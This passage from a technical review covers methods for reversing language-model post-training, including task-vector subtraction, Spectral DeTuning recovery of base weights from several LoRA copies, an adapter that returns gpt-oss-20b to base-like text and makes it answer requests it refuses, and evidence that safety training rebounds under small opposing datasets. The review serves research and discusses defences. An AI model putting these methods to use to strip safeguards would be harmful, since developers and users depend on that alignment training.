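On most other tasks, even the rank-32 adapters scored about as well as full fine-tuning. However, the base models scored 0 on TAT-QA because the prompts did not specify an answer format, so the adapters were partly restoring formatting. All the training was supervised fine-tuning on moderate-sized datasets.

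Vasani and colleagues did not test subtracting an extracted adapter from the fine-tuned model. Subtracting a rank-32 Nova adapter would leave 56 to 65 per cent of the update's squared norm, so the weights would still be at least 75 per cent as far from the base as before.

The weight changes from chat training are harder to compress. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared low-rank versions of the Llama 2 7B Chat update with a one-bit version, which keeps only the sign of each weight's change and gives every change in a matrix the same size. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the one-bit version takes as much storage as a rank-128 adapter with 16-bit numbers. Its benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10.

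| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 13.6 | not tested |
| Base + rank-16 update | 42.6 | 7.1 | 4.73 |
| Base + rank-128 update | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Base + one-bit update | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Chat | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |

The one-bit update did better than the rank-128 update on two of the three tests. Tuning its scale factors to match the chat model's outputs raised its scores to 45.0, 20.2 and 6.47. If the entries of ΔW are normally distributed, the one-bit version captures 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the squared norm, spread over many directions. A low-rank adapter is therefore not always the best small correction. The rank-16 model also scored well below the base model on GSM8K, as Klear-Reasoner SFT did on mathematics when Qi and colleagues kept only part of its update.

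Heavier fine-tuning makes both low-rank and one-bit compression less accurate. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the average change per weight grew by a factor of 4.4 and the average singular value by a factor of 7. The paper then compressed the updates of five heavily fine-tuned models. Truncated SVD lost 36 per cent of performance at an eighth of the original size, which is rank 256 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. One-bit compression lost 56 per cent at a sixteenth of the size. Adding a low-rank correction for the error left by one-bit compression reduced the loss to 6 per cent, at the same total size as the truncated SVD.

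### What returns as instruction tuning is scaled down

Lowering λ weakens all directions equally instead of removing some completely. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) lowered λ in steps of one eighth for 18 pairs of base and instruct models. They tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains some solved examples, on 21 language tasks. They also measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to open-ended questions with GPT-4's answers. The last column gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, from the instruct model to the model with the best few-shot score.

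| Model | Few-shot score, base | Instruct | Best score (λ) | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 (0.25) | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 (0.5) | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 (0.5) | −10.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 (0.75) | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 (0.625) | −0.9 |

All 18 models had their best few-shot score at some λ below 1, and 17 of them scored higher there than at either end. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same tasks they report, which probably exaggerates the smaller gains. A score above both ends also means the intermediate model has not simply returned partway to the base model's behaviour.

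In many of the larger models, instruction following hardly changed until λ was well below 1. At λ = 0.625, Llama-2 70B had lost at most 1 per cent of its win rate, and its few-shot score was 5.9 per cent higher than the instruct model's, although only 39 per cent (0.625²) of the update's squared norm remained. Subtracting a rank-64 adapter from one of the Nova models would remove a smaller share than this scaling did. Scaling and truncation change the weights differently, but the share of squared norm removed is a poor guide to how much of the behaviour has gone.

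### Why a halfway model need not behave halfway

A network's layers multiply one another's effects, so averaging two models' weights does not average their outputs. For example, a network with weights a and b that computes y = b × a × x returns x when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. Averaging the two versions' weights makes both 0, so the output is 0 for every input.

Models that share most of their training usually, but not always, avoid this problem. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) interpolated between a small instruct model and checkpoints from a long SFT run on mathematics, and found no pronounced drop in accuracy along the way. They found severe drops between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more additional training.

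The change is smoother between instruct models and reasoning models. *MI-Distillation* (2026) found that the worked answers from such mixtures shifted gradually from short to long reasoning as λ increased. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) proves that accuracy rises steadily with λ under two assumptions. The first is that the reasoning model is at least as likely as the instruct model to answer each question correctly. The second, which already contains most of the conclusion, is that the mixture's success rate stays close to a straight line between the two models' rates.

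Even without a drop, the effect need not be proportional to λ. Wu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 examples and added the update to the instruct model at different strengths. The average mathematics score was 56.2 without the update, 59.0 at half strength, 59.5 at full strength, 59.9 at 1.5 times full strength and 57.9 at double strength. Halving this update would remove only about 15 per cent of its benefit, although differences this small may partly be noise.

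Scaling back an update can also restore abilities that the training damaged. Baumann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four kinds of puzzles and text tasks in turn, and after each stage kept only a fraction of the update. This recovered much of the lost performance on the other tasks when the model was trained with SFT, but little when it was trained with GRPO, probably because GRPO had done less damage.

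### Subtracting an unwanted trait

Negative values of λ are useful when ΔW represents something the model should do less. *Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour, compute the update and subtract it from the original model. The subtraction is meant to remove a behaviour rather than restore an earlier model.

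In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tested this on toxic text from LLaMA-2-7B. They suspected that a toxicity update also contains changes that any fine-tuning would make, such as those supporting general language ability. To separate these, they looked for output directions that the toxicity update shared with updates from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics and Roman history. They then subtracted only the part unique to toxicity.

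| Edit | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtract the whole update | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtract the unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

The last row gives two averages because each toxicity dataset had its own update. Damirchi and colleagues' conclusion that plain subtraction fails to reduce toxicity effectively holds for ToxiGen but not for RealToxicityPrompts, where it removed two thirds of the toxicity. Its side effects were considerable, and the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.0 to 30.1. Subtracting only the unique part worked better on every measure except the GSM8K score for one of the two toxicity updates (14.5 against 14.7).

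The separation works only for updates of limited rank, such as LoRAs. A full-rank square update can affect every output direction, so if all the updates were full-rank and square, the method would classify everything as shared and leave nothing to subtract. Applying it to full-weight training would require first truncating the updates and choosing how many directions to keep.

Stronger subtraction has diminishing returns. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) subtracted skills from image classifiers using updates taken from other models. At λ = −0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the targeted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At λ = −1, it fell by 35.2 points on the target and by 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. Beyond that, target and control accuracy fell at the same rate, so the extra subtraction only damaged the model.

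It's also hard to predict which other abilities subtraction will damage. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of methods for making language models forget, subtraction should in theory work when the unwanted task is unrelated or opposed to the abilities worth keeping. But *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), which subtracted individual skills from models that control robots, found that the cosine of the angle between two skills' updates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much removing one damaged the other. The near-right angles between SFT and reinforcement-learning updates therefore don't guarantee that subtracting one will preserve the behaviour produced by the other.

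In the same experiments, a robot model relearned a subtracted skill far faster than a model that had never learned it. The researchers infer that subtraction masked the skill rather than erasing it, but related skills left in the model could also have sped up the relearning.

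## Reconstructing the original weights from several adapted copies

Subtracting an update requires the base weights. Someone without them can sometimes calculate them using only several LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. Spectral DeTuning, a method by Horwitz and colleagues, does this without using training data or running the model.

For each weight matrix, copy i has the weights

W'ᵢ = W + Mᵢ,  rank(Mᵢ) ≤ r

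where W is the original matrix and Mᵢ is the adapter's update. The developers have merged the adapters into the weights, so only the sums W'ᵢ are visible. Spectral DeTuning looks for the W and Mᵢ that minimise the total squared difference between W'ᵢ and W + Mᵢ:

1. Take the average of the copies as the first estimate, W*.
2. Subtract W* from each copy and keep the r largest singular pieces of the difference. This is the best rank-r estimate of Mᵢ for the current W*.
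3. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its copy and average the results. This gives a new W*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until W* stops changing.

Suppose W is a 3 by 3 matrix of zeros, and each of three copies has a rank-1 adapter that adds 9 to a different diagonal entry. The average of the copies is diag(3, 3, 3). Subtracting it from the first copy gives diag(6, −3, −3), whose largest rank-1 piece is the 6. Removing that piece from the first copy leaves diag(3, 0, 0). The same step leaves a 3 in each of the other two copies, in the entry its adapter changed, so the new average is diag(1, 1, 1). The next round gives diag(⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the error keeps shrinking by a factor of three per round.

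The r rank-1 components of a real adapter differ widely in strength, and the method often converged slowly or inaccurately when it removed all of them from the start. Horwitz and colleagues therefore begin at rank 1 and double the rank whenever progress stalls. With this schedule, 98 per cent of Stable Diffusion layers reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with 40 per cent without it.

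The ranks of the adapters can be inferred from the copies themselves. The difference between two copies is Mᵢ − Mⱼ, so its rank is at most rᵢ + rⱼ, and normally equals that sum. If the pairwise differences between three copies have ranks 40, 72 and 96, the adapters must have ranks 8, 32 and 64. Horwitz and colleagues solve the general case by linear programming, and got every rank right in hundreds of combinations.

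### Two copies are too few, but three can be enough

With two copies, the wrong W can fit perfectly. Let P₁ be any p singular pieces of M₁, and P₂ any p pieces of M₂. Move both into the estimate, so that W* = W + P₁ + P₂. The remainders are

W'₁ − W* = (M₁ − P₁) − P₂,  rank ≤ (r − p) + p = r
W'₂ − W* = (M₂ − P₂) − P₁,  rank ≤ (r − p) + p = r

Both satisfy the rank limit, so the two copies do not distinguish W* from W. In the 3 by 3 example, diag(9, 9, 0) fits the first two copies as well as the true matrix of zeros does.

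With only two copies, Spectral DeTuning's estimate stays at their average and does not reach even one of these false solutions. The copies differ from their average by opposite matrices, so the pieces that step 2 extracts are also opposite, unless singular values are tied, and they cancel in step 3.

A third copy with an independent update rules out this family of solutions, because W'₃ − W* = M₃ − P₁ − P₂ has rank r + 2p. It also rules out every other false solution if the three updates have independent input directions and independent output directions. Suppose subtracting some W* from the three copies leaves remainders N₁, N₂ and N₃, each of rank r or less. Then N₁ − N₂ = M₁ − M₂, which has rank 2r, so the output directions of N₁ must lie among those of M₁ and M₂ together. Comparing the first and third copies shows that they must also lie among those of M₁ and M₃ together. Only M₁'s output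 directions satisfy both conditions. The error W* − W equals M₁ − N₁, so its output directions also lie among M₁'s. The same argument starting from the second copy shows that they lie among M₂'s. M₁ and M₂ share no output direction, so the error is zero.

Three copies therefore contain enough information to determine W exactly, as long as the matrix has room for 3r independent directions. Rank-64 adapters need 192 directions, well within the size of the matrices in a 7-billion-weight model.

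### The experiments

Horwitz and colleagues tested three source models: a vision transformer (ViT) that classifies images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each ViT copy on a different dataset. For Stable Diffusion, they used style adapters that users had posted on Civitai. They trained the Mistral copies themselves, each on a random 80 per cent of the same dataset. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the weight error, so a drop of 1 means the error is ten times smaller.

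| Source and training | Copies | Rank | Error of one copy | Error of the average | Error after recovery | Behavioural distance, one copy → recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, classification | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 | 0.1 → 0.000001 |
| Stable Diffusion, styles | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 | 0.514 → 0.009 |
| Mistral, SFT | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 | −1.0 → −9.3 |
| Mistral, DPO | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 | −3.1 → −14.7 |

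The behavioural measures differ between models. The ViT row gives the distance between internal activations on 5,000 images, and the Stable Diffusion row gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The Mistral rows give the logarithm of the distance between text embeddings, so a more negative value means the embeddings are closer. In every row, the recovered model behaved much more like the original than the fine-tuned copies did.

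"Exact" recovery can leave larger errors in a few matrices. In one Stable Diffusion run, the logarithmic average of the error improved by ten orders of magnitude, but the plain mean squared error fell only 45-fold because a few layers had not converged. The images were still nearly identical to the original model's. Recovery of the SFT Mistral was less consistent, with a mean behavioural distance of −9.3 and a standard deviation of 6.9, which could reflect a mixture of near-perfect matches and failures.

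The method needed more than three copies partly because real updates are uneven in strength. If the updates are perpendicular, step 2 confuses one copy's pieces with another's in the first round whenever the stronger piece is more than n − 1 times as strong as the weaker one, where n is the number of copies. That threshold is two for three copies and seven for eight. Starting at rank 1 helps because the strongest pieces come out of the average first.

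An experiment with different adapter ranks also suggests that the algorithm, rather than a lack of information, limits recovery. With five ViT copies, Horwitz and colleagues reached an error of −15.6 at rank 8 and −13.5 at rank 16, but only −4.8 at rank 32, hardly better than an untreated copy in the main experiment. Three independent rank-32 updates would span only 96 of the 768 directions in these matrices, so five copies should have been enough to determine W.

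Overlap between the updates may explain why the SFT Mistral needed the most copies. Averaging n unrelated updates of equal size should divide the squared error by n. Averaging divided it by about 7 for the 8 DPO copies, but by only about 4 for the 12 SFT copies. These reductions correspond to an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.02 between DPO updates and 0.17 between SFT updates. The SFT copies had evidently learned something in common, which makes it harder to separate their updates from the source weights.

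### What the preference-trained copies contained

The DPO result is the closest of the four to reversing alignment training, but the published figures seem inconsistent with the reported training order. Horwitz and colleagues report that each DPO model continued the training of one of the SFT models, so its distance from the original Mistral should include the SFT update. Instead, the DPO copies had a squared error about 17 times smaller than the SFT copies, their text was closer to the original model's, and their updates overlapped much less. DPO would have had to undo about three quarters of the SFT change to produce the smaller error, but Qi and colleagues found that later-stage updates were nearly perpendicular to SFT updates.

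A more likely explanation is that the merged copies contained only the DPO adapters, without the earlier SFT adapters. If so, the experiment recovered the original weights from preference-trained copies but did not undo SFT and DPO together.

None of the copies came from reinforcement learning on sampled answers. The algebra doesn't depend on the training objective, so the method should also work on several RLVR runs that used LoRA and started from the same model. It recovers the weights the copies started from, so applying it to several people's LoRA fine-tunes of a released assistant would recover the assistant's weights, with its alignment training intact.

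### When the method fails

All the copies must come from the same source. When Horwitz and colleagues added a copy derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set derived from version 1.5, its difference from every other copy had full rank, so it was easy to find and remove. Differences in adapter rank matter less. Six Stable Diffusion copies with ranks from 8 to 100 gave an error of −14.5 and an LPIPS distance of 0.073. This was worse than with equal ranks, but the LPIPS distance was much lower than the untreated copies' 0.462.

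The updates must also be independent, and LoRA training does not guarantee this. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on classification and summarisation. Adapters that started from the same random A matrix had very similar A matrices after training, even when their tasks differed. With different random starts, the A matrices had little in common, though the B matrices remained fairly similar.

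If the A matrices were identical, no number of copies would be enough. Each copy would be W + BᵢA, and for any matrix C of the right shape,

W'ᵢ − (W + CA) = (Bᵢ − C)A,  rank ≤ r

so W + CA would fit as well as W. The copies would still determine how W acts on inputs that A ignores, but not on the r input directions that A reads, which are the ones the adapters changed. A developer could therefore prevent recovery by training every released adapter with the same frozen A.

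If the matrices are similar but not identical, W is still determined in principle but is harder to find in practice. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that 500 LoRAs, trained from the same Mistral model on different tasks, had most of their information in 16 or fewer shared directions per layer. However, the directions outside the shared ones may be enough to separate the updates, since Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights from Mistral copies trained on largely the same data.

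Recovery also depends on the numerical precision of the saved copies. The error of 10⁻²² in the DPO experiment corresponds to about 10⁻¹¹ per weight, a difference far too small for bfloat16 to record in weights of ordinary size. The researchers must therefore have merged the adapters in a more precise format. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each entry separately, so the differences between the saved copies and W would no longer be low-rank.

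Recovering the original weights W depends on each update Mᵢ having low rank, and full-weight fine-tuning removes that constraint. If Mᵢ can have any rank, every possible W fits every copy. Limiting the estimated updates to rank r doesn't solve this, because the rest of each update stays in the copies. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) models a full-weight update as a low-rank signal plus a remainder that behaves like random noise. Even if Spectral DeTuning removed the signal perfectly, averaging n independent remainders would only divide their squared error by n, so matching the ten-billion-fold improvement on Stable Diffusion would take around ten billion copies.

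Averaging the models could still bring the weights part of the way back to the original, because separate reinforcement-learning updates from a common start are nearly perpendicular. Given the cosines Qi and colleagues measured between updates, the average of five models with updates of equal size would be 45 to 48 per cent as far from the starting weights as each model is.

Full-weight fine-tunes retain some evidence of their ancestry. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used the rank of weight differences to identify related LoRA models. For full-weight fine-tunes, it had to use a different distance measure, and it reconstructed three of five family trees perfectly. This method identifies which models are related but does not recover a missing ancestor's weights. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have extended exact recovery to full-weight fine-tunes.

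### A single copy

With one copy, the original weights could be W'₁ minus any matrix of rank r or less. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank-64 adapter, that leaves 520,192 numbers undetermined. Spectral DeTuning returns the copy unchanged, because the average of one matrix is the matrix itself.

A strong enough update may still be visible in a single copy. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied rank-1 edits that change one fact in a model, such as the country where an airport is located. These edits are often so strong that they dominate the largest singular components of the edited matrix. The researchers deleted up to 15 of those components without using the original weights, then checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's.

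| Model | Original next token restored, best setting | KL divergence from original, before → after deleting 15 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 95% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J 6B | 80% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 8.99 → 1.53 |

This is approximate distribution recovery, measured only on prompts about the edited facts. It can't recover the original weights, because the deleted pieces also contain some of the original matrix. It is also unlikely to work for reinforcement learning, whose updates are very small relative to the weights. Similarly, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) argues that when a LoRA update's largest singular value is small relative to the original matrix's, the update needs a lot of amplification before it dominates the output. With a single post-trained model, the remaining option is to train an adapter towards base-model behaviour,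 with the aim of recovering the distribution rather than the original weights.

### A defence that withholds part of the source

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against this reconstruction in 2024. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models that run on phones. It removes the four largest singular components of each original weight matrix before the model is distributed. Authorised users get the missing information through their adapters, part of which stays in secure hardware.

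Against this defence, Spectral DeTuning left a high weight error on Stable Diffusion 1.5 however many adapters it used, because the strongest pieces of W are missing from every distributed copy and comparing copies can't recover them. Two alternative defences failed, one that derived the secret part from random numbers and one that derived it from the adapter itself. In the second case, each copy is still W plus a low-rank matrix, which is the problem Spectral DeTuning solves.

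High weight error did not fully protect the model's abilities. Without the secret part, the match between images and prompts, measured by CLIP score, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Fine-tuning on 100,000 images raised it to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The defence also depends on never releasing the complete original weights, so it can't protect a model whose developers publish a complete merged copy.

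## Training an adapter to bring back base-model behaviour in language models

When only the post-trained model is available, the simplest approach is to resume next-token prediction on ordinary text while training only a small adapter. Jack Morris did this with gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and the resulting model produces text much like a base model's. It is less clear how closely it matches the model OpenAI had before post-training.

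### The gpt-oss-20b-base experiment

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes them as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both are reasoning models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and OpenAI has not released the versions from before post-training. The smaller model has 21 billion weights in a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs (the experts) and uses only a few for each token.

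Morris first tried to get base-like text out of the model with prompts, but this failed. VentureBeat reports that a conversation with John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, then led him to try a low-rank change to the weights. If post-training had left most of the pretrained knowledge in the weights, a very small change might be enough to make the model write like its base again.

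The adapter had rank 16 and changed only the MLPs in layers 7, 15 and 23, according to *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the model card that Morris posted under the username jxm. It had 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Morris trained it on web pages from FineWeb, a public collection, with no chat formatting, and then merged it into the model's weights.

These figures don't quite fit together. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, and each expert has a 2880 by 5760 matrix and a 2880 by 2880 matrix. The number of parameters in rank-16 adapters for all the experts in three layers would be

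16 × (8640 + 5760) × 32 × 3 = 22.1 million

The published count is 2.7 times as large, so the adapter probably had a higher rank or covered more of the network than the card describes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rank 16 in three layers is enough, although the change was still small.

The sample outputs on the card read like fragments of web pages. After "What is the capital of France?" the model lists more trivia questions instead of answering. It turns a greeting into a reader's comment on an article, and continues "google.com/" with a string of advertising codes. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it gets the next two lines right and then makes up its own verse. The model no longer reasons step by step by default, and it answers some requests that gpt-oss-20b refuses.

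Morris also found that the recovered model could reproduce three of six book excerpts word for word. The adapter is unlikely to have learned those passages from a small sample of web pages, so they had probably survived post-training in the weights. Other fine-tuned models can show this kind of recall too. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface made it produce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Morris's result is hard to interpret because nobody has reported how many of the six excerpts the original gpt-oss-20b or its true base would reproduce.

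### Predicting web pages is a different target

Morris claimed only to have recovered the base model's distribution, "with some error". The adapter could not have restored the base model's weights, because the MLPs in most layers stayed as OpenAI released them, with whatever changes post-training had made.

Whether the distribution came back is harder to judge, partly because the training had a different target. For a model that predicts web pages,

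average loss = H(web) + KL(web ‖ model)

where H(web) is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can reduce. Training therefore moves the model towards the distribution of the web pages. Distribution recovery would require a small KL(base ‖ model), and the two goals coincide only if the base model predicted those pages perfectly.

Suppose that at some point in a text, web authors use either of two words equally often. The base model gives the words probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and the post-trained model gives them 99 and 1. Training on web pages moves the probabilities from 99/1 towards 50/50, passing 70/30 on the way. A short run with a small adapter might stop near the base model, while a longer run would go past it. The loss on web pages would keep improving throughout, so researchers could not use it to find the best place to stop.

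The gap between web text and the base model could be especially large for gpt-oss. VentureBeat reports that some developers thought OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models heavily on synthetic data, because the models were strong at mathematics and code but weak at creative writing. If pretraining included that synthetic text, the true base model's output may resemble web text less than the output of Morris's version does. Natural-looking output would then be a sign that the adapter had moved the model past its base behaviour. Only OpenAI can measure the error, because no one else has the true base model.

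### Did the adapter remove the assistant?

Critics of the experiment argued that the adapter had left the assistant character intact. They said post-training teaches a model how this character behaves and also trains it to treat nearly any text as part of a chat with the character. The adapter may have removed only this second tendency.

Morris's model card supports at least part of this objection. It warns that the model will not work as a base model inside the gpt-oss chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. According to the card, the model still seems to work as an assistant there, though Morris expects it to be somewhat worse than the original. VentureBeat also reports that a plain-text dialogue between a human and an assistant sometimes makes the model respond like a polite chatbot again.

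The objection fits a broader theory about personas. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it, pretraining on text by many speakers teaches a model to simulate their characters, and post-training then forms the assistant from fragments of them. A rough way to write the model's prediction is as a mixture:

p(next token) = w × p_assistant(next token) + (1 − w) × p_document(next token)

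Here w is the probability the model assigns to the text being a chat with the assistant. Post-training changes p_assistant and pushes w towards 1 on almost every input. Training on web pages lowers w on that kind of text. Once w is close to zero on web pages, p_assistant has almost no effect on the loss, so p_assistant barely changes with further training. When the input looks like a chat, w is high and the model responds as the trained assistant.

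There is evidence that a true base model also has something like an assistant in it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested this with Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which both have public base versions. The researchers took the direction in the instruct models' internal activations that corresponds to the default assistant, and added it to the base models' activations while they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions tended to be from the point of view of helpful human characters. The researchers conclude that the assistant direction mostly comes from helpful, harmless personas already in the base model, and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

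A polite answer to a plain-text dialogue is therefore weak evidence for the objection, because a base model might well produce one too. Morris's model also carries out reasoning tasks in the chat template, which is stronger evidence, because a model that had seen little or no text in that format during pretraining would not be expected to do so. The critics are probably right that the adapter preserved much of the assistant's trained behaviour, at least inside the template. The adapter may still have recovered the base model's distribution on ordinary documents, where w is low and the remaining assistant behaviour makes little difference.

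### RLHF models that stayed worse at prediction

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) had a more pessimistic result in *Predicting vs. Acting*, an earlier attempt to restore next-token prediction. They compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with three RLHF models derived from them (Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo RLHF). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news, instructions and chats. The RLHF models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, even on chats.

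Li and colleagues then continued pretraining both the base and the RLHF models on text from the same collections, but the RLHF models still had worse perplexities. The paper charts these perplexities without giving figures, but it reports numbers for a related test in which Llama 2 predicts the last word of a story passage. The number of guesses it needs depends on how many wrong words it ranks above the right one.

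| Model | Exact match | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

This test depends only on the order in which the model ranks the words, so RLHF evidently changed that order as well as the model's confidence. This matters for reversal because a single adjustment to the spread of the model's probabilities could repair the perplexity if the model were only overconfident, but it could not restore the ranking. These figures describe the models before any retraining, so they don't show how much of the original ranking retraining would recover.

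The results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because Li and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They trained the base models on the new text too, so the RLHF models had to match base models that were also improving. If continued pretraining lowered a base model's loss from 2.00 to 1.90 and an RLHF model's from 2.30 to 1.95, the RLHF model would still be behind the further-trained base model, but it would predict the text better than the original base model did. Their comparison would count this as a failure to recover, although it would be compatible with a successful reversal.

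Morris had no base model to compare with and judged the result largely by reading samples. A model can write convincing web text even if its loss is noticeably higher than its base model's. Li and colleagues might well have found the same deficit in gpt-oss-20b-base if they had been able to test it.

Differences in post-training may also matter. The RLHF models learned from human preferences about whole responses, while gpt-oss learned to reason at length, and nothing is known about how far each moved from its base. The length of the retraining could matter too, but Li and colleagues do not state it in their account of the experiment, and they conclude only that recovery is not trivial. Adapter size is a less likely explanation. They describe ordinary continued pretraining rather than a small adapter, so if low rank were the obstacle, their models should have recovered more completely than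 Morris's.

They also found that RLHF models gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text the models had written themselves, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text by people, the RLHF models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Post-trained models were most certain when continuing their own text, especially when they both wrote and read it in the default assistant persona. Web pages contain little such text, so an adapter trained on them might not reverse this increase in certainty.

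### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to expect reversal to be easy. They define *inverse alignment* as returning an aligned model to within a small distance of its earlier state using far less data than the alignment took, and call a model *elastic* if some simple procedure can do this. They predict that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution during alignment (*resistance*), and that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it reverts when later trained in the opposite direction (*rebound*).

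The argument treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, so its loss on a dataset is also a compression rate. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity among all its training data, and the best overall compression favours the largest dataset. Ji and colleagues derive what happens when a small amount of new data is added to a large pretraining set and a much smaller alignment set. Up to a constant factor,

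change in fit to alignment data ≈ k × change in fit to pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. They compare this with two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, and the constant were 1, new data that raised the KL divergence from the pretraining text by 0.0001 would raise the divergence from the alignment text by 0.1.

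This theorem simplifies real training by assuming a vocabulary of two tokens, a model that perfectly stores the first few levels of a tree of possible texts, and data whose probabilities follow a power law. Ji and colleagues name the power law as the main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem for reversal is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together. In practice the alignment data comes last, and later training often overwrites what a model learned earlier, whatever the size of the dataset.

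The theorem also predicts a worse fit to both the pretraining and alignment datasets. It implies that a model loses its alignment faster than its pretraining, but a model can move away from its alignment data without moving closer to the base model. For reinforcement learning, even k is hard to define, because the model generates its own training text and there is no fixed alignment dataset.

### Testing resistance and rebound

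To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during SFT of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. The first kind of training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The table shows averages over the three models and three pairs of checkpoints.

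| SFT data | Average loss, backwards | Average loss, forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.201 | 0.240 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.192 | 0.217 |
| BeaverTails (safe responses) | 0.242 | 0.256 |

The individual gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. They may not reflect resistance, because the two directions used different training text. If the earlier checkpoint's answers are more predictable, perhaps because they are shorter or more repetitive, any model will have a lower loss on them. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help show whether the gaps come from resistance or from the text. The experiment moved models only between checkpoints from one SFT run, so no model returned to its base.

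To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and then levelled off. A version of the experiment on safety showed the same pattern. Rebound was stronger in larger models among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with more pretraining among TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

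This result shows that a little opposing data can quickly undo a trained behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model returns to its pretrained distribution. Training on negative reviews directly teaches the opposite behaviour, so scores would fall even if the model had no tendency to revert, and a model with a higher starting score has more room to drop. Measuring the KL divergence from the base model during the second stage would show whether the model is returning to the base distribution or moving in a new direction.

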